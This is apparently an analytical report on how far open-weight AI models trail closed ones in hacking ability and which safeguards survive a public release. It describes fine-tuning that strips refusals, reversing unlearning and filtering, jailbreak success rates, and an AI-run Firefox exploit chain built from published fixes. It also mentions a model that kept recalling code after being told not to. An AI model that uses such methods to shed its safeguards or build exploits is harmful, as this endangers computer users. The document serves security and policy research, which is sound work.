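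Moonshot reports similar figures on its Kimi blog, where K3.1 Pro scores 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming work, against 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. But these results are a poor guide to the model's skill at hacking. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits before releasing it. K3.1 Pro may therefore trail closed models by much more in security than in programming.

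### Why the measurements disagree

Even for a single model, GLM-5.2, estimates of the lag range from about two months to almost seven. The lowest comes from the security company Semgrep, which tested how well models detect a common flaw that lets website users open other people's records by changing a number in a request. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Mythos. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on a general index.

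| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting one kind of flaw (Semgrep) | Mythos | about 2 months |
| General index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short security tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined security benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined general benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
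| 32-step network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

The lag is shortest on the narrowest task and greatest on the longest one. Small differences in reliability add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has about a 19 per cent chance of completing 32 steps without an error, compared with about 72 per cent for a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. The two would be hard to tell apart on any single step. Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, so the actual effect is smaller.

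Public tests also tend to understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private CAISI test that requires rewriting a program in another language, they scored 42 and 78.

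One reason may be that models have seen the public material in training. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code, which can expose the altered lines. It kept doing this even when told not to. Irregular has seen closed models recall code too, so the problem affects both open and closed models, though not necessarily equally.

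The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. K3.1 Pro's lag is 52 days if the count stops when Moonshot announced it and 64 if it stops when people could download it. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for security, because Moonshot could monitor every user until the model was downloadable. The starting date can vary too, since Raschka counts only closed models available to the public. His method would ignore Mythos Preview and start from the next public model to reach its level, which shortens the measured lag even though selected defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for months.

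When closed models improve suddenly, a small difference in an open-weight model's score can change its measured lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in February and a new one scores 57 in April. An open-weight model that scores 39 in August is six months behind, because the February model had already matched it. If it scores 41, only the April model had matched it, so it is four months behind. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's security index, so there was such a jump in April 2026. That jump may explain why CAISI put GLM-5.3 four months behind and Epoch put it six to seven.

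Testers also have to choose which software and prompts to use with each model. Better agent software can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. An attacker who spends weeks improving the software around GLM-5.3 may get more out of it than AISI or CAISI would in a standard test.

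To find out the most the closed models could do, CAISI and AISI switched off their outer safeguards in capability tests, but ordinary customers can't switch them off. Someone who wants to write exploits and can't get past those safeguards may already find a slightly weaker open-weight model more useful than the best closed one, so for that attacker the lag could in practice be zero.

### What keeps the lag short

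Developers of open-weight models can copy ideas that have already worked. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek explained in its paper on R1 how to improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Published weights also reveal a model's design, so a competitor can examine how Kimi K3 divides its work among 896 subnetworks, called experts, without repeating all of Moonshot's experiments.

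A developer can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from further training. Z.ai announced it 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, and announced it 99 days after K3. Reinforcement learning suits exploit writing because a program can automatically check whether the target ran the attacker's commands.

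Distillation is a third way to catch up. For example, a developer might send 100,000 broken programs to a leading closed model, record how it repairs each one, and train its own model to reproduce those steps. This is far easier than discovering a good method by trial and error. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

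Distillation mainly passes on skills that appear in the recorded answers. The Decoder raises this as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. Public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a developer would find few complete exploits to copy. Even if this limited K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests, and Z.ai published it within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement. Z.ai could not simply buy access to Mythos Preview, so it probably didn't copy that model directly, although it may have learned from other closed models.

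### What could widen it

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback. A company that runs a coding assistant can see which suggestions programmers accept and use that to improve the next version. A developer whose users run the model on their own computers doesn't get this data. The open-weight developers Moonshot and Z.ai run their own services, so they get some feedback, but they lose a customer's feedback when that customer moves to another host.

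Interconnects argues that the long-run lag depends more on economics than on technical skill, since revenue pays for further research. Training also takes chips, and in July Moonshot had too few even to serve its subscribers. If American export rules make chips scarcer, Chinese developers could have to wait for equipment even if they know how to build a better model. Methods that need less computing power would offset part of the shortage.

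Raschka acknowledges that closed laboratories may also have reached today's scores earlier with models they never released. In that case, the true lag is already longer than the publicly measured one. If the laboratories start keeping more of their best models internal, outsiders will have no outputs from those models to distil, which should slow the outsiders' progress. The publicly measured lag could still shrink, because open-weight models would be catching up with older public ones. Defenders would benefit from the longer true lag only if the laboratories let them use the unreleased models.

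## Which safeguards survive a public release

A developer can guard against misuse in three ways. It can control access to the model by filtering requests, having staff watch for abuse, and banning accounts. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these access controls and can cheaply train away the refusals. Restoring the missing knowledge usually takes the most work, though researchers disagree about how much more.

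Suppose a closed model receives 1,000 requests for help breaking into computers. The model refuses 800, a filter blocks 180 of the remaining 200, and the developer's staff stop ten of the last 20, so ten succeed. Closed developers increasingly combine imperfect safeguards in this way, a strategy that *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence in depth. If the weights are released and the same people run the model on their own machines, without the filter or the staff, 200 requests succeed. If they also train the refusals away, the model will attempt all 1,000 and fail only where it lacks the skill.

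Filters can still help honest users of open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank could put Shieldstral between its customers and a downloaded model, but an attacker would not install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves such filters off its list of 16 unsolved problems and concentrates on measures that a downloader can't simply switch off.

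### Refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests and suitable replies, or by rewarding it for declining. This training changes how the model responds but doesn't remove its underlying knowledge, so a small amount of further training can undo it.

Some open-weight models rarely refuse in the first place. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 less harshly, calling its safeguards and security "mixed", but its assessment also covered resistance to hijacking. CAISI reports that in joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks.

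In simulated tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison reflects what an attacker would face in practice, but it doesn't show that Claude's refusals would hold up if Anthropic published the weights. The nonprofit FAR.AI also found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeated the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their developers can fix those faults for every user at once.

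*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, is the broadest test of whether refusals survive changes to the weights. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether each answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. It counted only altered models that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model that has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker.

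For each of the 21 models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, at least one kind of tampering raised the harm score above 0.74. The score measures how helpful an answer looks, not whether the advice would work. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran further tests on models of up to 70 billion, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A larger model costs more to retrain, but these results give no reason to expect that its refusals would be harder to remove.

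Some of the nine kinds of tampering were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters should check afterwards that it still refuses harmful requests. Hossain concludes in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once others can modify it.

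Researchers have also tried unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, probably because unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it. Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

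### Leaving material out of the training data

To keep a model from learning something, a developer has to find the relevant documents among trillions of tokens of training text. It can block websites known for dangerous content, run a quick check on everything else, and pass suspicious documents to a slower, more accurate classifier. It then deletes what the classifier flags and trains the model on the rest. In Deep Ignorance, a project that Casper and colleagues describe, this filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

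The filter misses some dangerous documents and deletes some harmless ones. Suppose 100,000 documents out of 100 million are dangerous, and the filter catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It deletes 99,000 dangerous documents and misses 1,000, but it also deletes about a million harmless ones. The Deep Ignorance filter also removed many harmless documents. Filters may do worse in languages their makers tested less. A developer may discover that a filter has failed only after an expensive training run, when the only remedy is to start again.

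Filtering seems to work best on large technical subjects such as biological threats, where several projects have greatly reduced what models know. It has done less to prevent simple behaviour such as writing abuse, which a model can piece together from ordinary language, and it has failed on some narrow scientific topics. OpenAI tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues can't say exactly why some attempts succeed and others fail, partly because developers rarely disclose how much they removed.

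A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use documents that contain it. The Deep Ignorance model could answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a paper or textbook with the answers. An attacker could connect such a model to a search engine, though nobody seems to have tested whether a large model with no knowledge of a subject can find the right documents as well as one with thorough knowledge of it.

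### How much retraining undoes the removal

An attacker can undo a model's refusals by changing its behavior, but to undo data filtering, they have to collect the missing material and train the model on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing other safeguards.

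Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made filtered knowledge even harder to restore. They filtered out medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and at intervals during the original training they reversed the usual adjustment, shifting the weights to make predictions of medical text worse. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Stronger suppression reduced the model's ability to predict other text, but the trade-off improved as models got larger.

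A month earlier, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) had challenged the whole approach in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They compared two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Deep Ignorance model, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They retrained both on questions about hazardous biology, updating the weights 293 times. The filtered version lagged behind, as earlier research had found. When they repeated the experiment with an extra step that took little compute, most of the lag disappeared.

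| Version | Correct on questions used in retraining | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with the extra step | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |

On new questions, filtering's advantage shrank from about 15 percentage points to six. With only three runs of each version, those six points could be chance. Rosati and colleagues were able to make the unfiltered version relearn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any data. Slow relearning in one experiment therefore doesn't prove that the missing knowledge is hard to restore.

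Rosati and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument that the amount of information a model holds about a subject does not determine how quickly it can learn that subject. Two students may both know no Italian, but the one who speaks Spanish will learn it sooner. Their simple model holds no information about the removed material, yet recovers it in a single training step. A developer that wants to promise slow relearning therefore has to show how the model responds to retraining, because a list of deleted documents is not enough evidence.

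Filtering still looks like the best available option, since neither refusals nor unlearning has a comparable record, but undoing it may not cost much. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If restoring the knowledge costs $50, DETER's factor of 20 raises the price to $1,000, which might deter a teenager but not a ransomware gang. Retraining a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more, whether or not its training data had been filtered. Obtaining the missing material could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, especially for knowledge that few people have written down. But much of what a model needs to learn about software flaws is public, because defenders need it too.

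### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept getting better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as training continued, though the company had not set out to train this ability. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced cuts to these abilities when it introduced the model in October. The company had removed the security material and tasks but kept the general programming ones.

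Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to achieve arbitrary code execution with the program's usual defences switched on. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

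| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but that matters little to an attacker who has several flaws to choose from. If the test results carried over to real targets, an attacker who tried three separate flaws would have a 99.3 per cent chance of exploiting at least one with the released model, compared with 99.9 per cent without the cuts and about 70 per cent with K3. Moonshot would have had to lower the score to K3's level or below to make a real difference to such an attacker.

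The cuts had the more limited effect of keeping K3.1 Pro from beating DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, on this test. By this measure, attackers who already had V4.1-Flash gained nothing from K3.1 Pro. Moonshot likewise says that it doesn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that the released model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As competitors release stronger models, that standard would allow Moonshot to release a more dangerous one.

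The research on filtering also provides little evidence of how long Moonshot's cuts will last. Deep Ignorance and DETER kept material out from the start of training, whereas Moonshot's Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. K3.1 Pro presumably retains what K3 learned about security in its original training. The cuts deprived the model of practice more than of knowledge, and an attacker may find practice easier to supply than knowledge.

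### Testing the version an attacker would make

A developer that tests only the release version of a model will underestimate the danger if users can easily change the model. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for misuse, as an attacker might, and measured what the altered version could do.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang reports that OpenAI concluded the release could add some new biological capability. On this test, however, the marginal risk (the risk beyond what people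 could already do with other models) was small because comparable models were already public.

Open-weight models have improved so much that those results are now mainly of historical interest, but few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Axios reported that Z.ai used its two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights to strengthen the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. Moonshot's uncut version of K3.1 Pro roughly shows what an attacker could regain by reversing the cuts, though an attacker who trained the model specifically for hacking might exceed 90.5 per cent.

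The results of tests on an altered model also depend on how hard the testers try. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian parliament that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer can learn little about what a government agency could do in a year from a test in which two engineers retrain a model for a week. Zhang proposes that developers specify in advance the attacker they are testing against, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Hossain and colleagues have published their testing software, so developers of smaller models at least have a common starting point.

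### The cost to defenders

Removing hacking knowledge from a model also takes it away from people who protect computers. A hospital rarely needs a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a software company may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and deserves an urgent fix. Bengio and colleagues note that the strong coding skills customers want are also useful for attacks. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive work.

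Moonshot's cuts could hurt defenders more than attackers, who need only one exploitable flaw. Suppose a company wants to know which of 200 flaws in its software an attacker could exploit. At the rates in Moonshot's test, the uncut model would confirm 181 of them and the released model 162. The company might give the 19 flaws that only the uncut model would confirm a low priority and leave them open for months. Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that abilities like these should spread gradually.

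One option is to make two versions of a model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a training technique that concentrates knowledge of a dangerous subject in a small part of the model. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. Defenders could use the complete version to work on exploits and the public one for everything else.

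The developer could most safely offer the complete version as a service on its own machines, since weights given to approved users can leak, as those of Meta's first Llama did. But a defence contractor that can't send its code outside its network couldn't use the service, and a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software may never get approval. The removal would mostly hurt these users, while defenders who already have access to a strong closed model would lose little.

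Casper and colleagues also consider ways to let people run part of a model while the developer keeps control. The user's machine could run most of the layers and the developer's server could run the rest, so the model would not work without the server. This adds a delay for every token, and users might be able to reconstruct the missing layers from those layers' outputs. A developer could instead tie a model to particular secure chips, which few customers have, or encrypt it so that people can run it only on inputs the developer has approved. The encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

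## Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting fixes before users install them

Someone who has trained a model to stop refusing still has to make an attack work, and getting from a flaw in a program to stolen money takes several steps. Open-weight models do best at the early steps. But in October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used one to go from published security fixes to stealing a file through the Firefox browser, spending about $1,000 on computing per attack.

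### The steps of an attack

Suppose a photo viewer reads a picture's size from the start of the file and sets aside that much memory. The programmer forgot to make the viewer check that the stated size is true. To make money from this mistake, an attacker has to:

1. **Find the flaw** among perhaps millions of lines of code.
2. **Confirm it**, for example by making a picture that crashes the viewer. Many suspicious-looking lines turn out to be harmless.
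3. **Build an exploit**, which makes the viewer run the attacker's commands instead of just crashing.
4. **Get past further protections.** The viewer may run in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which it can't open the user's other files.
5. **Reach a victim** who opens the picture, without alerting security software.
6. **Profit**, by selling what the victim's computer holds or demanding a ransom for it.

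An attacker has to complete all six steps, so a model that is excellent at finding flaws but can't build exploits is of little use to a beginner, though it could save an expert weeks of reading.

### Finding and confirming flaws

Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at security work, and Axios reports that Graphistry's tests gave a similar result. According to KrASIA, Z.ai has acknowledged that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, is better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

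Finding candidate vulnerabilities is much easier than confirming them. The Berkeley researchers behind the CyberGym benchmark also let AI agents search freely for new flaws in 60 projects. According to noze, the agents produced 759 crashes, but only 35 still occurred in the latest version of the software. After checking by hand, the researchers confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

That is 84 crashes for every confirmed flaw. However, a program can rerun all 759 inputs on the latest version without an expert's help, which leaves people only about four crashes to examine per confirmed flaw. This makes noze's warning about the expert time required somewhat overstated. The agents also used older models, and newer ones may produce fewer useless crashes.

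False alarms are a bigger burden for defenders than for attackers. A volunteer who maintains a program has to read every report in case it is real, while an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works.

### Z.ai's 2,436 vulnerabilities

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Accounts differ on how many were severe. Axios reported that more than 1,000 were critical or high in severity. SC Media described 1,097 as "medium-to-high", a description that SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, attributes to Z.ai.

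Z.ai's public record of its findings, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), gives the breakdown:

| Severity | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Critical | 107 |
| High | 990 |
| Medium | 1,286 |
| Low | 53 |

The critical and high categories add up to 1,097, so Axios described the claim correctly. With the medium category, the total would be 2,383.

Outsiders can check very few of these findings, because Z.ai had made just 53 of them public by mid-August, or about 2 per cent. The published findings include flaws in the Linux kernel, Apple's Safari browser and the FreeBSD operating system. All the entries on the ledger's front page have numbers in CVE, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A CVE number usually means that the software's maker or another outside body accepted the report.

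Keeping the other 2,383 secret is normal practice. A responsible finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix, because publishing sooner would help attackers. But the secrecy prevents anyone from checking how many of the findings are genuine or whether Z.ai rated their severity fairly.

Z.ai's ledger doesn't show how many flaws have been fixed. Maintainers have probably fixed most of the 53 public ones, since flaws are usually published after a fix, but there is no figure for the rest. Anthropic (2026) counts fixes for the flaws its own models found. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12 per cent. Anthropic has people review its findings before it reports them. If maintainers fix even reviewed reports this slowly, most of Z.ai's findings are probably still unfixed.

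The total is also a poor measure of what a model can do alone. noze found that Chinese security companies and university laboratories submitted most of the entries. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364, or 56 per cent, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted another 325. Nobody has published how much of the searching and checking their staff did.

The average flaw had been in the code for 26.6 years, and the oldest dated from 1981. That could mean the models can find flaws that generations of programmers missed, or that nobody had looked at much of this code for a long time. Attackers can now use the same model to search this code.

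### From a crash to control of the computer

Models succeed less often when they have to turn a flaw into an exploit. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, where it only had to trigger a known bug. ExploitGym asks for working exploits in 869 tasks involving ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. noze reports the results that Z.ai published for a two-hour time limit:

| Model | Weights | Tasks solved | Share of 869 |
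|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 29 | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 105 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 181 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 216 | 25% |

A 12 per cent success rate is still useful to an attacker who has many flaws to try. Routes other than the intended flaw work just as well for the attacker, although they distort testers' measurements. On ExploitBench, which uses only V8, the share of milestones that models reached through the flaw the testers had chosen ranged from 36 to 83 per cent.

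The designers of modern browsers assume that attackers will sometimes take over the part that displays web pages, so they run that part in a sandbox, which keeps the attacker from reading the user's documents. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that some of the flaws Anthropic's model found in Firefox were ways out of the sandbox. To use one of these flaws, an attacker must first take over the sandboxed part through a different flaw.

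To find these flaws, Mozilla let the model alter the sandboxed code, as if an attacker had already compromised it. Defenders can therefore look for a flaw that would enable one step of an attack without working out the other steps, while an attacker needs all the steps to work together.

### What a published fix gives away

An attacker can avoid much of the searching by waiting for someone else to find and fix a flaw. For example, if a photo viewer's maintainer adds a line of code that rejects any picture larger than its stated size, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to learn where the flaw is and roughly what would trigger it.

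Open-source projects usually make such changes in public. Users get them later, after the developers have tested and packaged a new version.

This used to be a manageable risk, because working backwards from a fix took time and rare skills. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Mandiant of 25 flaws, 16 of which took a month or more to exploit. (An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that some users haven't patched.) The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix.

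Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI speeds this up. They took 18 security fixes to SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and gave each one to six Claude models with the safeguards switched off. The models also received Mozilla's severity rating and copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after each fix, but not the maintainers' private notes or the test that came with the fix. The models had no internet access.

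Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It then built working exploits for eight of them in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws but exploited only two, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each.

AISI had found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on short security tasks, so an open-weight model might already have managed one exploit by June. But Mythos Preview was far more reliable. When Xiao and colleagues gave three of the models 50 attempts to trigger each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

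These exploits worked on SpiderMonkey running by itself. In the complete browser, an attacker would still have had to get past Firefox's other protections.

### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of the complete attack with an open-weight model. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor would only have to load the page, without clicking or downloading anything.

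GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. For each version, it used only information that was public on the day of release. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

In one attempt, GLM-5.3 picked out an upcoming fix for a memory bug and worked out how to read and change memory inside Firefox. The browser's protections still blocked access to the target file, so the model added more stages to the attack. It also diagnosed crashes and abandoned approaches that weren't working.

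Every successful attack on the most recent versions needed both a flaw from the patch gap and a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27.

The repair makes the six successes less alarming as a guide to the future, because the attacks on the latest versions relied on the same unpublished weakness. Someone attacking Firefox 159 in the same way would need a new one. But GLM-5.3 had kept breaking into new versions for more than a month, and the weakness was fixed only because the researchers reported it.

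The $1,000 figure also leaves out most of what Epoch AI spent. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, or roughly $17,000 for each of the six versions, including early trials and building a realistic offline test environment. The six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of the total. Ament and colleagues designed the test to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker would struggle to pay for the preparation. A criminal group could afford it, and could then attack later versions for about $1,000 each.

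The researchers paid providers, including Z.ai, to run GLM-5.3, and no provider refused a request or stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could describe it the same way. Because the providers did not intervene, it made no difference in this case that anyone can run the model privately.

### Chrome held out

Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues caution against concluding much from this, since better instructions or a stronger model might have worked. They say Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due a few days later, might do better.

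The failure still shows that attacking a real browser is much harder than ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 had scored well. To succeed against the current version of Chrome, the model had to find a usable flaw and get through every layer of protection, and it received no credit for partial progress.

The result doesn't show which part of Chrome's defences protected it. Google may have had fewer exploitable fixes waiting to ship, in which case other software makers could copy its release schedule. Or the model may have lacked a second flaw like the one it used in Firefox, in which case the protection will last only until somebody finds one.

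### How long users are vulnerable

For the 18 fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time from publication to the Firefox release was 19 days. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, users are vulnerable for 17 days before they can install the fix. An attacker who needs a month is too late to exploit users who update promptly.

The table shows how many days an attacker has a working exploit before the fix is available, depending on how quickly each side works.

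| Wait from published fix to release | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 0 | 17 | 18.5 |
| 7 days | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The 19-day figure comes from Firefox 148 and 149, released four weeks apart in February and March 2026. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If every fix went into the next weekly update, users would wait at most seven days for it, and three and a half on average. An attacker who took two days to build an exploit would then have, on average, less than two days to use it before the update arrived, instead of 17.

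Epoch AI's results show that the real improvement is smaller. Mozilla was already releasing updates about every eight days when it shipped the six versions that GLM-5.3 broke into, but each one lacked some fixes that Mozilla had published before that version came out. A weekly schedule limits the wait for a fix only if developers put each fix into the next update, and many fixes first spend time in test versions.

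Under those conditions, an attacker can start again every week. Someone who begins on release day and needs two days has a working exploit for the remaining five days of the week. Repeating this for a year would cost about $52,000 in computing, provided each version contained flaws the model could use. An attacker who started as soon as a fix became public could be ready before the new version was released.

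Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and move fixes from test versions to the public version faster. They also advise against publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, because fewer people can review or test a secret change. Hurried testing is also risky, because a faulty update can break millions of browsers.

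A security update doesn't protect anyone until it is installed and running. Firefox downloads updates automatically, but the user has to restart the browser to apply them. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of the Windows computers it manages, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Hospitals and factories often run devices they can update only during planned maintenance, so a cheap exploit may stay useful against those devices for months.

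### Software without public code

Attackers can study a fix even when the source code is secret. Microsoft distributes Windows as compiled programs, which are processor instructions without most of the names and explanations that help people read code. Attackers can still compare a program's versions from before and after an update.

Xiao and colleagues gave Claude models the compiled code from before and after Microsoft fixed 21 flaws in the core of Windows, along with the company's short public notices about the flaws. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of them within six hours. It then built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close to building such an exploit in several attempts but never completed one.

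Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to lead to working exploits. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Companies use such ratings to decide what to patch first, so ratings based on what human experts find difficult may lead them to postpone the wrong updates.

Epoch AI didn't test open-weight models on compiled software, but Ament and colleagues expect this threat to grow. GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview on some measures of exploit writing. That result is a reason to take their warning seriously, but it is only weak evidence about Windows, where Opus 4.8 failed to exploit flaws that it did fairly well at triggering.

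### The software around the model

A language model on its own can only produce text. To attack or test a program, it needs a harness, which is software that runs the model's commands, returns the results, records earlier attempts and determines when to try again. Epoch AI spent much of its preparation on this kind of software.

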